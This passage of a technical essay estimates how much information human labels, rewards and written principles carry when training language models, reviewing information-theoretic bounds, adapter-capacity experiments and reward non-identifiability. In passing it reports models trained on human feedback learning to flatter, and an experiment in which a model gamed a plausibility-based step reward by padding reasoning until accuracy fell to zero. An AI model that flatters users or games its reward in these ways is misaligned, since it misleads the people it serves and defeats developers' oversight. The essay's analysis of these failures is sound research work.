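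For one-bit properties, a simple method comes close to the minimum number of labels. Suppose the developer can produce, for each property, a pair of responses that differ only in that property. The developer shows the pair to one rater after another until one answer leads by two votes. If each rater is right 84% of the time and errs independently, this takes an average of 2.7 labels per property and gives the right answer 96.5% of the time. For 1,000 properties, that is about 2,700 labels, compared with a minimum of about 2,200 for the same accuracy. Waiting for a lead of six votes takes an average of 8.8 labels per property and gives a 95% chance that all 1,000 answers are right.

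### Separate labels and overall labels

If the developer divides 100,000 labels equally among 20 properties, each property gets 5,000 labels, or 1,800 bits. With 1,000 properties, each gets 100 labels, or 36 bits, which is plenty for a yes-or-no property but far too little for one that takes 1,000 bits to describe. With 50,000 properties, each gets two labels, or 0.72 bits, which is marginal even for a yes-or-no property. The developer can also divide the labels unequally, using three for a simple property and thousands for a complicated one.

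But raters usually judge whole responses. Suppose the two responses in each pair differ in all 20 properties, and which response has each property is random. The rater tries to pick the response that satisfies more of the developer's 20 wishes but errs 16% of the time, and picks at random when the two are tied. For any one property, the chosen response satisfies the wish only 56% of the time, because the other 19 properties usually determine the choice. A label then carries about 0.01 bits about each property taken alone.

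But each of these labels is evidence about all 20 properties. The developer can reuse the same labels for each property, counting how often the chosen response had it. About 190 labels are enough to get each property right 95% of the time. The method with clean pairs would need about 55, so the method with overall labels needs between three and four times as many here. It doesn't require clean pairs, though, which may be impossible to produce for properties such as warmth and tact.

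The number of overall labels needed also grows in proportion to k. As in index selection, each property's influence on the outcome falls as 1/√k, and the number of labels needed to detect an influence grows with the inverse square of its size. The total is about nine labels per property, or about 9,200 labels for 1,000 properties. Each label carries about 0.21/k bits about each property, compared with an average of 0.36/k when the developer divides the labels among clean pairs.

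Properties that matter less to raters take many more overall labels to specify. Suppose the responses have each property to varying degrees, and one of the 20 counts for only a tenth as much as the others to the rater. Detecting the developer's wish about that property takes roughly 100 times as many labels, or nearly 20,000. The calculation also optimistically assumes that a rater makes no more mistakes when comparing 20 properties at once than when comparing one.

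### Cao's bound on a single signal

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, argues that for a fixed quality of feedback, no number of labels can bring the error below a certain level. On this view, a developer can't always make up for noisy labels by buying more, as they could if every label provided up to 0.36 bits.

Cao models feedback as a channel with two stages. A person has a target U, which is what they truly want. In a given context, they form an internal judgment H, which loses part of U because human attention and memory are limited. They then express H as a visible signal Y, such as a rating or a choice between two responses, which may lose more. The cognitive capacity is the most information that H can carry about U, and the articulation capacity is the most that Y can carry about H. A learner can't get more information about U from the signal than the smaller of these two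 capacities. Cao expects the first stage to usually be the bottleneck.

The lower bound comes from Fano's inequality, a standard result that links information to the probability of a wrong guess. Suppose there are V equally likely targets, so that a learner starts with log₂ V bits of uncertainty. A signal with capacity C leaves at least log₂ V − C. Now suppose that the learner guesses wrong with probability p. Someone who knows the guess could identify the true target if told whether the guess was right, which takes at most 1 bit, and, when it was wrong, which of the other targets was the true one, which takes at most log₂ V bits. The uncertainty that remains is therefore at most 1 + p log₂ V. Combining the two limits gives

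p ≥ 1 − (C + 1)/log₂ V.

For 20 independent yes-or-no wishes, the number of possible targets, V, is 2^20, so log₂ V is 20. After a single label that carries 0.36 bits, a learner picks the wrong target at least 93% of the time. Reducing the error to 5% requires a signal of at least 18 bits, or at least 949 bits for 1,000 wishes. The required capacity grows with log₂ V, and therefore in proportion to the number of independent wishes, k. Cao infers that serving many objectives, or many people with different values, requires feedback of proportionally higher fidelity.

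The general form of the bound multiplies this expression by the smallest loss that a wrong target can cause, so it is weak when a partly correct answer gets partial credit. For example, the loss might be the share of the 20 properties that are wrong. Two lists may differ in only one property, so the smallest loss is 1/20. With every possible list as a candidate, the bound then guarantees only that at least 4.7% of the properties are wrong after one label, compared with 42% from the counting bound.

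The number of labels doesn't appear anywhere in Cao's formula, and this is the basis for the claim that more labels can't help. But the formula describes a learner who receives one signal about the target. If n labels concern the same target and the raters' errors are independent, the learner has up to nC bits instead of C, and the bound becomes

p ≥ 1 − (nC + 1)/log₂ V.

For the list of 20 wishes, this falls to zero at 53 labels. The error can also become very small in practice. Asking about clean pairs until one answer leads by six votes takes about 176 labels for 20 properties and gets the whole list right 99.9% of the time. The formula for a single signal would give an error of at least 93%.

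Cao's claim holds in two situations. The first is when each target gets only one signal. Cao assumes this when analyzing a whole dataset, where every example has its own independently drawn target. For example, a chatbot might have a million users who each want something different and each give one rating. For any one user, the chatbot can learn from the other 999,999 ratings how people tend to express their wishes, but not what that user wants.

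The claim also holds when people compress their values in the same way every time. Suppose raters notice only 12 of the 20 properties. A million labels then carry at most 12 bits about the developer's wishes. A learner has to guess the other eight properties, so it gets four wrong on average and has a one in 256 chance of getting the whole list right. Once the labels have conveyed the 12 bits, further training can only fit the raters' habits. Cao suggests that this could help explain why models trained on human feedback learn to flatter.

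Real labels contain both random errors and mistakes that raters share. Collecting more labels reduces only the random errors, so the developer needs different raters or a different kind of feedback to fix the shared mistakes.

Cao pairs the lower bound with an upper bound on the error, which contains the term

√[(D + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

D is the KL divergence between what the learner believed before training and what it believes afterward, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. More labels improve the guarantee only when they share a target. If every label has a new target, D can grow by C with each label, so the term need not fall below √(C/2), which is 35 percentage points when C is 0.36 bits (0.25 nats). If all the labels concern one list of 20 wishes, a learner that picks one of the 2^20 possible lists needs a D of only 13.9 nats. With 100,000 labels and a δ of 5%, the term is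 then below one percentage point.

### The alignment dimension

A developer may not have the list of properties that the counting bound needs, and may know only that the right reward function belongs to some large class. Hanneke and colleagues ask for which classes a learner can succeed with a finite number of labels. In their setup, the base model produces m responses to each prompt, each either good or bad. The learner sees n prompts with every response labeled, and must then pick a good response from the m responses to a new prompt.

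Hanneke and colleagues define the alignment dimension of a class of reward functions using pairs of responses. Each pair has its own prompt, and prompts may repeat. In each pair, one response is good and the other bad, so d pairs have 2^d possible patterns. The class shatters the pairs if, for every pattern, it contains a reward function that produces that pattern. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which the class shatters some set of d pairs. They prove that a class is learnable if and only if its alignment dimension is finite.

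If the developer might or might not want each of k properties, there are 2^k possible reward functions, so the dimension is at most k. It equals k if every property has a prompt where that property alone decides which response is good. If the developer might want each of 20 properties in any subset of 300 situations, the dimension can reach 20 × 300 = 6,000.

The alignment dimension does not depend on distinctions that the learner never needs. Suppose every prompt has two possible responses. The first is always good, and the second is good on some prompts and bad on others, in any pattern. With infinitely many prompts, no finite set of labels could reveal the whole pattern. Yet the alignment dimension is zero, and a learner needs no labels. It draws several responses from the base model and picks the first response if it appears. If only the second appears, the second is almost certainly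 good, because the base model gives a good response reasonably often and several draws would almost certainly include one.

In this example, a reward model trained to mark each response as good or bad could reproduce every label and still wrongly mark the second response as good on new prompts. Hanneke and colleagues give another example in which any such reward model fails if it is fixed during training, before it sees the candidates, though a learner that compares the candidates succeeds. They leave open whether a reward model with finer scores, like those developers normally use, could avoid the problem.

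Their own method learns to compare two responses and then runs a tournament among the m candidates. If B of the candidates are bad, every good response beats all B of them. A bad response can beat at most the other B − 1, so a response with the most wins must be good, as long as every comparison between a good and a bad response comes out right. Apart from logarithmic factors and an unspecified constant, the number of labeled prompts that suffices is

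n ≈ (m²/f) × d,

where f is the acceptable error rate. If the base model is right half the time and the developer accepts 5% errors, eight candidates are enough, and m²/f is 1,280. The unspecified constant means that a developer can't use the formula to set a budget, but it does show that the requirement grows roughly in proportion to d.

The proof that some labels are necessary uses d shattered pairs, with an independent coin toss deciding which response in each pair is good. The n training prompts have m responses each, so they reveal at most nm of the tosses. If d is more than 4nm², at least three-quarters of new prompts will offer only responses from pairs the learner has never seen. Whichever response it picks then has a 50% chance of being bad. Averaged over the tosses, it errs at least 37.5% of the time, so at least one reward function in the class gives it an error rate at least that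 high. With two responses per prompt, 100,000 labeled prompts cannot guarantee a lower error rate if the dimension d exceeds 1.6 million.

This argument resembles the counting bound, but it measures failure for the hardest reward function in the class and the hardest set of prompts. It also assumes conditions that favor the learner. The true reward function is in the class, and the labels contain no errors and mark every response as good or bad, whereas a preference label only compares two responses. Hanneke and colleagues name learning from real preference labels as an open problem.

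### Agreement on many objectives

Labels are only one way for people to convey what they want. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) allows any exchange of messages among A agents, some human and some AI, each with its own prior beliefs and private information. There are k objectives, and each assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every possible state of the world. The agents exchange messages until, with high probability, any two agents' expected values for every objective differ by at most ε.

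Nayebi proves that for some objectives and prior beliefs, any method of communication needs a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to

k × A² × log(1/ε).

The agents in this proof are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, so neither better reasoning nor more computation can remove the requirement.

A simple example shows where the factor k comes from. Suppose a person knows the right value for each of k unrelated objectives, and an AI knows only that each value lies between 0 and 1. To bring the AI's estimate of one value to within 0.05, the person has to identify which of ten equal intervals contains it, which takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Information about one objective doesn't help with the others, so k objectives take about 3.3k bits. At 0.36 bits per label, 1,000 objectives would need at least about 9,200 labels.

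The hard case in Nayebi (2025), an earlier version of the paper, uses a uniform prior that all the agents share. They begin with identical beliefs but still have to communicate because they hold private information. The factor A² looks too large for this case. All the agents could report to one of them, who would combine the reports and send back the result, so the number of messages would grow with A instead of A². The amount of communication would still grow with k, since this happens even with two agents.

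Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is "inherently intractable" and that developers should agree on a short list of objectives. The bound supports a weaker conclusion, because the number of labels grows only in proportion to the number of objectives, k, and 9,200 labels is a tenth of an ordinary labeling budget. The requirement becomes impossible to meet only if the number of objectives is enormous, as in Nayebi's extreme example of a separate objective for every state of the world. Fifty yes-or-no features give about 10^15 states, and no amount of labeling could cover an unrelated objective for each, but people's wishes about different states are rarely unrelated.

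Nayebi defends the idealized agents by arguing that anything hard for them must be at least as hard for real people and models. That follows if the objectives are the same, but the proof assumes the most difficult objectives, while a real developer has imperfect raters and may have much easier objectives. The criterion is also symmetric, so it is met even if the AI persuades the person to share its view.

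Nayebi proves stronger bounds for narrower kinds of communication. If each bit of a message can shift the odds between states by only a limited factor, and the agents first reconcile their different priors by a particular procedure, the amount of communication required also grows with the number of states. If agents instead learn about each other's beliefs by random sampling, and those beliefs differ only about rare situations, the number of samples they need is inversely proportional to the probability of those situations.

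Rare situations cause the same problem for labels. If a property matters on one prompt in a million, a random set of 100,000 prompts has a 90% chance of missing it. Yet that property may need only a few labels if the developer writes prompts that test it. Nayebi recommends concentrating oversight on the cases that matter most for safety, because covering all cases equally would take too many resources.

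Nayebi's upper bound shows that ideal agents can always reach agreement, after a number of messages that grows at most in proportion to

k × A² × S + k³ × A⁷ / (ε²δ²),

where S is the number of states and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The k³ appears because the objectives share a single allowance for failure, so each one gets only δ/k, and the cost per objective grows with the inverse square of that. The proof therefore leaves a wide gap between the number of messages that might be necessary and the number that is certainly enough.

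### The estimate of 20 billion demonstrations

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* bases its case for low-dimensional values on the number of demonstrations an AI would need to learn values by watching experts. It estimates that values with 1,000 dimensions would require at least 20 billion demonstrations, while values with ten dimensions would require about 200 times fewer.

The figures come from a theorem that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004. In their method, an expert performs a task, and k features, each between 0 and 1, describe every moment of it. The expert's unknown reward is a weighted sum of the features, and each later step counts for less by a factor γ. The learner averages the expert's total for each feature over many demonstrations, then looks for a way of acting that produces the same totals. If all the totals match, so does the reward, whatever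 the weights are. To come within ε of the expert's reward with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

demonstrations. With k = 1,000, γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 21 billion. With k = 10 it comes to 120 million.

The theorem gives a number of demonstrations that is sufficient, but the essay treats it as necessary, even though its footnote quotes Abbeel and Ng's wording, "it suffices that." A sufficient number can be far higher than the number needed, because the proof may be conservative or the method inefficient.

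In this case, much of it does. Abbeel and Ng measure the mismatch between two sets of totals by the straight-line distance across all k features, so their proof requires each total to be accurate to within ε/(2√k). But they also assume that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Under that assumption, an accuracy of ε/2 on each total is enough, because the reward can't be off by more than the largest error in any total. The factor k then disappears from the formula, leaving

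n ≥ 2 / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ).

For 1,000 dimensions, this gives 21 million demonstrations instead of 21 billion. Increasing the dimensions from ten to 1,000 now multiplies the number required by only 1.8.

The essay's calculation also uses a much stricter tolerance than the 10% it states. It sets ε to 0.1, but ε is an absolute amount of reward. When γ is 0.99, the total reward can reach 100, so the tolerance is actually 0.1%. A 10% tolerance means an ε of 10. The original formula then gives about 2.1 million demonstrations, and the version without the factor k gives about 2,100.

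So the theorem provides no evidence that 1,000-dimensional values are unlearnable, but it doesn't show that they are easy to learn either. The method assumes that someone has already identified the 1,000 features and can measure them. It also copies the expert's results without working out the weights, so the learner might not know what the expert would want in a new environment where the features trade off differently.

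### Prior knowledge and worst cases

These results start from different kinds of prior knowledge, and some describe an average case while others describe the hardest one.

| Result | Growth with the number of properties | Assumed prior knowledge | Case considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting bound | Proportional to k | A probability for every list of wishes | Average over lists |
| Cao | Capacity proportional to k | A set of equally likely targets | Average over targets, one signal each |
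| Hanneke and colleagues | Roughly proportional to d | A class that contains the true reward | Hardest reward and prompts |
| Nayebi | At least proportional to k | Each agent's prior beliefs | Hardest objectives, ideal agents |
| Abbeel and Ng | k ln k is sufficient | Known features and a weighted-sum reward | Any weights |

The lower bounds all grow because their unknowns are unrelated. These are independent wishes in the counting bound, coin tosses for separate pairs in the work of Hanneke and colleagues, and objectives that give no information about each other in Nayebi's. If knowing one wish helps to predict another, k overstates the number of unknowns in an average case. But a worst-case bound falls only if the developer can rule out some combinations completely, because the hardest case might be an unlikely one.

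An average-case bound can also be far too low for a developer with unusual wishes. Suppose a learner starts out 99% sure that the developer wants polite answers. Specifying the developer's preference then takes only 0.08 bits on average, because the learner's guess is nearly always right. A developer who wants blunt answers has to convey 6.6 bits to correct the guess, which is the information in about 18 labels at 0.36 bits each. A developer with 20 such wishes would need the information in about 370 labels, compared with fewer than five for a typical developer.

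For the same 20 properties, the minimum number of labels depends mostly on how finely the properties might vary across situations. At 95% accuracy, it rises from 40 to about 12,000 if the developer might want each property in some of 300 situations and not in others, with no pattern to which ones.

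## Why a few bits can change a lot of behavior

One reliable label can move a model by ten bits per response, as in the list-of-sources example. There is no general limit on how much change each bit can cause.

### The password example

The alignment researcher John Wentworth asked how many bits of optimization one bit of observation can add. In his setup, a system receives a randomly chosen goal, observes something about its surroundings and then acts. He measured optimization by how many bits an outsider could learn about the goal from the outcome alone. He conjectured that each extra bit of observation adds at most one bit of optimization.

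Simple cases fit the conjecture. Suppose a lamp lights when exactly one of two switches is on, and someone else sets the second switch at random. A person who sets the first switch without seeing the second has no control over the lamp. Seeing the second switch provides 1 bit of observation and gives the person full control of the lamp, which is 1 bit of optimization.

The pattern fails when a channel requires a password. Suppose the channel delivers a million-bit message only if the sender also gives the right 50-bit password, and otherwise delivers a zero. A sender who has to guess succeeds about once in a quadrillion tries, so the outcome carries about a billionth of a bit about the goal. A sender who has seen the password can deliver all million bits. With a one-bit password, a guess works half the time and conveys about 500,000 bits per message, so seeing that one bit adds another 500,000.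 This gain grows without limit as the message gets longer, so *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) answers Wentworth's question with "arbitrarily many."

A one-for-one limit does hold for other measures of control. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd prove that each bit of information a controller gathers about a system lets it reduce the system's entropy by at most one additional bit. The online essay *Do-Divergence* gives a similar limit by comparing the actual distribution of outcomes with the one that would result if the controller took the same actions with the same frequencies but ignored its observations. The KL divergence between the two can't exceed the mutual information between actions and observations. For example, a demon that sorts n gas molecules into one half of a container produces a divergence of n bits, so its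 actions must carry at least n bits of information about the molecules.

The password example satisfies this second limit exactly. For any one message, a sender who guesses the password delivers the message with probability 1/2^50, and a sender who knows the password delivers it every time, which is a divergence of 50 bits. The million bits measure how many different messages the sender could have chosen.

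The password example shows that a system's behavior can change by far more bits than the system takes in. It isn't a model of feedback, because a password is information about the environment, whereas a preference label is information about the goal. The number of bits of feedback limits how many different models training can produce. If a developer supplies b bits and everything else about the training is fixed, there are at most 2^b possible models, but each can differ from the base model by any amount, on any number of prompts. The password also contains none of the message, which the sender must already have. Likewise, a language model gets most of its content from pretraining.

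### How much room training needs

Researchers can test how much information training puts into a model by restricting how much of the model it can change. The most common restriction is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes each weight matrix W and adds a correction, so that the model uses

W′ = W + γBA,

where γ is a constant and B and A are two thin matrices that training can adjust. The number of columns in B is the rank. At rank 1, the correction to each matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row. The trainable matrices together are called an adapter.

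*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured how much adapters can store by training them to memorize sequences of random tokens. Random sequences contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. On a small model, adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. Rank-1 adapters on two Qwen2.5 models stored at least 2 bits per parameter and were still improving when training stopped.

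Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with adapters of ranks 1 to 512 and compared the results with full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. It searched for the best learning rate for each. In training on example answers, high-rank adapters matched full fine-tuning, while low-rank ones fell behind after a number of steps that depended on their rank, apparently because they ran out of capacity.

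The lab used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. Even rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning. The lab chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining data included material that improves mathematical performance, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. In a larger run on harder problems with a Qwen3 model, training went almost identically at every rank tested, and all the versions learned to backtrack and check their work.

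The lab had expected this because of how a policy gradient update works. The update is the change in weights that would make the sampled response more likely, multiplied by a number that depends on the reward. Once the model has produced the response, only that number depends on the reward, so the update can't carry more information about the reward than the number does. The lab's high estimate for the whole run is 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters, which at 2 bits each could hold 6 million bits, or almost 19 times as much.

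More adapter capacity can reduce accuracy. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on very hard mathematics problems, and accuracy was 79% at rank 1, 73% at rank 64 and only 5% at rank 128. Thinking Machines Lab saw no such collapse, which Kazakov and Javat attribute to differences in batch size, learning-rate schedule and other training details. A differently structured adapter did better than rank 1, reaching 84%. Under the same training, neither Llama 3.1 8B nor Apertus 8B got above 4% with any adapter reported. The rewards followed the same rule for all three models, so the gap must come from differences between the models before training or in how they responded to the settings.

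### Denser rewards

If an adapter's rank has to match the information in the reward, richer rewards should require higher ranks. In the Stanford course project *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, Gernitis tested this prediction with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. One reward scored only the final answer, a second scored every reasoning step, and a third scored every token by how closely the model matched a larger "teacher" model. Gernitis trained the model on each reward at five ranks and with full fine-tuning, three times per setting.

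| Reward | Accuracy at rank 1 | Accuracy with full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 55% | 55% |
| Every step (at its peak) | 47% | 48% |
| Every token | 43% | 42% |

Gernitis concludes that the reward's information content doesn't determine how much capacity training needs. The experiment was probably too short to show that. Each run generated 1,600 responses, so the final-answer reward supplied at most 1,600 bits. The token-by-token reward covered more, but still at most about 2.5 million tokens. In tests by Tan and colleagues, a rank-1 adapter on a similar model held 2.3 million bits, and an adapter with that much capacity might never have filled up. The accuracy figures also come from only 100 test problems. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) combined both kinds of reward on a model of the same size and also found that rank had little effect, with average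 rewards between 0.824 and 0.844 from rank 8 to rank 128.

### Thirteen parameters

Training a rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters doesn't show how much of that capacity the training uses. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) trains far fewer parameters. Its method, TinyLoRA, finds the strongest directions in each weight matrix and fixes several random ways of recombining them. Training adjusts only the numbers that set how much of each recombination to add, and many layers can share these numbers.

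With 13 such numbers, which take up 208 bits at 16 bits each, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on a test of grade-school mathematics from 76% to 91%. With 120 numbers, accuracy reached 95%. Training on written solutions reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120.

The result was similar on harder problems. Training 13 parameters on competition mathematics raised the same model's average over six tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, while full fine-tuning raised it to 55.2%. Training 13 parameters therefore produced about two-thirds of the full gain, and training 196 produced 87% of it.

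Given the base model and the fixed random matrices, training could produce at most 2^208 different models, so whatever the final model learned about mathematics from the rewards fits in 208 bits. Choosing the best of seven learning rates adds less than 3 bits. This result is the clearest evidence that a large improvement to a base model can require very few bits.

It is less clear what the 13 numbers changed. The untrained model scored 76% in the grade-school experiment, but the comparison for the harder experiment lists it at 88% on the same test. The second figure comes from other researchers' setup, so the 12-point gap must come from differences in prompting, answer format or scoring. Part of the improvement from 76% to 91% may therefore be better presentation. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only needed a different style, such as longer answers.

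The effect's size also depends on the base model. A Qwen3 model reached 94.7% with 13 parameters, while a Llama model needed about 500 to reach 85% and barely improved with fewer than five. The researchers note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from a small share of tokens, predictable from the base model's uncertainty, and concludes that the training makes a simple, low-dimensional correction.

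### Why mathematics says little about values

The experiments with small adapters rewarded one property, the correctness of an answer. Thirteen numbers stored in 208 bits can encode 208 yes-or-no choices, but nobody has shown that they can set even 20 properties separately. They can't if the properties come in degrees, because small adjustments to 13 numbers can move at most 13 quantities independently, however precisely a computer stores the numbers.

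Correctness is also unusually easy to specify. Developers all want the same answer to 17 × 24, and a model that has read many textbooks has already learned much about what makes an answer correct, which a few rewards can strengthen. But developers disagree about bluntness, when to refuse, and how much to defer to a user, so the feedback has to specify which of several familiar behaviors a particular developer wants, and in which situations. Automatic checks of mathematics also make far fewer mistakes than raters do. Morris and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to science or creative writing.

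An experiment by Tan and colleagues is a better comparison for an unusual wish. Most of the training questions asked for a detail from a record in the prompt, but a few asked for a random code that appeared only in the training answers. Training on example answers stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes, while reinforcement learning stored none of it. During reinforcement learning, the model generated 1,536 answers for a code that came up 64 times in the training set. At most 10 were right, so the model was almost never rewarded for the correct code. The adapter had enough capacity to store the codes, since it had 2.2 million parameters and the 18 codes held only about 120 bits in total.

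An arbitrary company rule, such as offering refunds for 37 days, is like one of these codes. The base model is unlikely to produce it by chance, so rewards alone would rarely teach it. A general preference for brevity is much easier to teach, because the base model often gives short answers.

### The dispute over efficiency

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's essay on reinforcement learning estimates that switching from predicting text to reinforcement learning cuts the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to a million. The higher figure applies to long tasks in which the model produces a million tokens before getting feedback on whether it succeeded.

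The essay acknowledges that these figures are only upper limits on what a model learns. It explains the method's success by arguing that reinforcement learning builds great skill in a narrow area and improves other skills less. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually interfered with learning another. On this view, a developer who rewards five properties shouldn't expect the model to acquire the other 15, although narrow training sometimes has broad effects.

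The main explanation for why a few bits can change a lot of behavior is that they concern success at the task, unlike most of the information in text. Morris and colleagues add that when a model samples many responses, features unrelated to the reward tend to cancel out, while features that earn reward add up.

Tan and colleagues' test on three-digit addition is consistent with this reply. Training on example answers and reinforcement learning both raised a small model's accuracy from 77% to about 94%. Measured relative to models trained on other additions, the model trained on example answers stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, while the one trained with reinforcement learning stored about 57. Most of those 193 bits evidently weren't needed to reach that accuracy. The model trained with reinforcement learning still stored some information about its examples because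 a rewarded response contains a full answer, which training can then reinforce. The one-bit limit restricts what rewards can teach about answers the model doesn't already give.

The reply has the same restriction. Reinforcement learning works well when the desired behavior is only a few bits away from what the base model does, but it would be hopeless for teaching a language from scratch. This is one reason why developers often train on examples of the desired behavior before giving rewards. Both sides therefore expect reinforcement learning to fail on the planted secrets and succeed on familiar mathematics. They disagree mainly about how much the shortage of bits matters for tasks between these extremes.

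Richer feedback can save computing time. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reports results from Qwen's developers, who continued training a model in two ways. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU hours and reached 67.6% on a mathematics competition, while having a teacher model score every token took 1,800 GPU hours and reached 74.4%. The second method requires a teacher that already behaves as desired. In Gernitis's experiment, token-by-token scores from a teacher led to lower accuracy than simple checks of the final answer, perhaps because the scores rewarded resemblance to the teacher rather than correctness.

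Further gains from reinforcement learning also require steeply increasing amounts of computation. Using results for OpenAI's reasoning models, Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that training needs about 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from giving a model 100 times more computation when it answers. A shortage of bits may contribute to this, but it doesn't by itself predict that ratio.

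The shortage of bits is hardly a problem for a developer who wants to specify 20 yes-or-no properties of a model's behavior. Even at 1 bit per 10,000 tokens, 20 bits would take only 200,000 tokens if every bit concerned those properties. It matters more whether the base model sometimes behaves as desired, and whether the reward distinguishes that behavior from others that look similar.

### Written principles and AI feedback

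Developers can also describe the behavior they want in writing. The Oxford Martin initiative estimates that a token of text carries about 3 bits for a well-trained model, so a 1,000-token document carries about 3,000 bits. At 0.36 bits per label, raters would need more than 8,000 labels to match that. Some of the 3,000 bits concern only the wording, but a sentence such as "admit when the evidence is weak" can still determine the model's behavior in hundreds of situations if the model already has a concept of weak evidence.

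Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses such sentences as principles for training a model. The model first criticizes and revises its own responses in light of the principles, and the developer trains it on the revisions. An AI judge then compares pairs of responses according to the principles, and its choices replace human labels about harmfulness. In Anthropic's tests, people judged the resulting models less harmful than models trained with human labels on harm.

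Anthropic researchers tested an extreme version in 2023 by training models with a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity." The largest models learned to be generally harmless from it, and they stopped expressing interest in goals such as power, although the principle contained nothing about such goals. More detailed principles still gave better control over particular kinds of harm. The bit counts predict this pattern, because each departure from a concept the model already has needs further description.

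An AI judge can use a set of written principles to label a million pairs of responses. The labels add selection pressure, but no information about the author's wishes beyond what the text and the judge's training contain. If the judge applies "honest" differently from how the author meant it, the labels train the model toward the judge's version.

Correcting such a mismatch can take far more information than stating the original principle. In the earlier example of honesty in 300 kinds of situation, selecting the concept took about 10 bits. If the judge's concept differs from the author's in 30 of those situations, and the 30 follow no pattern, specifying them takes about 137 bits. At 0.36 bits per label, that requires at least 380 labels. A sentence could identify them in fewer bits if they had something in common that the model recognized, such as all being about medicine.

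The author also has to notice the mismatch. If it affects a tenth of situations, 20 random checks have a 12% chance of missing it. Adding more AI judges may not help, because models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes.

In Gernitis's experiment, the step-by-step reward came from a model that judged how plausible each reasoning step looked, without knowing the correct answer. The accuracy of the model being trained first rose from about 38% to 48%. It then learned to keep adding plausible steps until it ran out of space without giving an answer, and its accuracy fell to zero. The way the training code divided responses into steps and added up their scores made the failure worse. But the scores rewarded plausible steps when the developer wanted solved problems, and the two were close enough for accuracy to improve during the first 20 to 40 rounds of training.

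## What the feedback leaves undetermined

Feedback underspecifies a model's behavior when several different behaviors fit the feedback equally well. Training still produces one of them, but the developer's wishes don't determine which. In Gernitis's experiment, for example, a reward for plausible steps also improved the model's answers for a while, and then ruined them.

Suppose a developer wants a model to admit uncertainty. The feedback can fail to specify this in three ways, each with a different remedy. The developer may have too few labels, as in the lower bounds calculated earlier, and can fix this by collecting more of the same kind. The labels may also miss the prompts where the property matters, such as questions about drug doses for children. In that case, a few hundred labels on those questions might help more than a million on cooking questions. Finally, some differences would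 not show up in this kind of label however many the developer collected, so only a different kind of feedback can help.

### Differences that comparisons can't reveal

Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes no Bradley–Terry prediction. This is harmless when a developer trains with one reward model but can do harm when several are combined. One model might score all answers to a prompt near 2 and another might score them near 50. If the developer used the lower score for each answer, it would always come from the first model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, avoided this by adding a term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

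Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which changes to a reward each kind of feedback would miss even with unlimited data. In their setting, an agent moves from state to state, earns a reward at each step, and discounts later rewards by a factor γ. Take any function Φ of the state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole episode, the additions come to

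Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀),

because every later state's Φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If Φ is the same for all starting states, every episode's total shifts equally and no comparison between complete episodes changes.

For a language model, the state is the text so far, so comparisons of complete responses can't show which parts of a response earned the reward. If we ignore discounting, giving 2 points to the first paragraph and 3 to the second fits the labels as well as giving 4 and 1. This ambiguity is harmless if the developer only wants the best policy, since that policy is the same under both reward functions. Comparing fragments of responses would remove the ambiguity, provided that raters' errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly.

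Even raters who never made mistakes would reveal only the order of the outcomes. Scores of 3, 2 and 0 for a good, a middling and a bad outcome would fit their labels as well as scores of 3, 1 and 0. But a gamble with equal chances of the good and bad outcomes is worth 1.5 under both sets of scores, so getting the middling outcome for sure is better than the gamble under the first set and worse under the second.

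Two rewards that give an action the same value in one environment can give it different values in another. Suppose a developer infers a customer-service agent's reward from an expert's actions, and half of the customers who get a refund stay. A reward of 2 for each customer who stays and 0 for each who leaves makes a refund worth 1 on average. A reward of 0 for staying and 2 for leaving also makes it worth 1, so the expert would act the same way under both. If refunds later keep 90% of customers, a refund is worth 1.8 under the first reward and 0.2 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the probabilities of an action's outcomes change in the new environment, a reward that fits the old data could give that action any average value.

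That result applies to demonstrations and to other feedback that depends only on the average reward of each action. Comparisons between actual outcomes would distinguish the two rewards in the refund example, but they can't determine the value of outcomes that never occur in training. Combining different kinds of feedback, or feedback from several environments, can reduce the ambiguity.

### Labels pooled from different people

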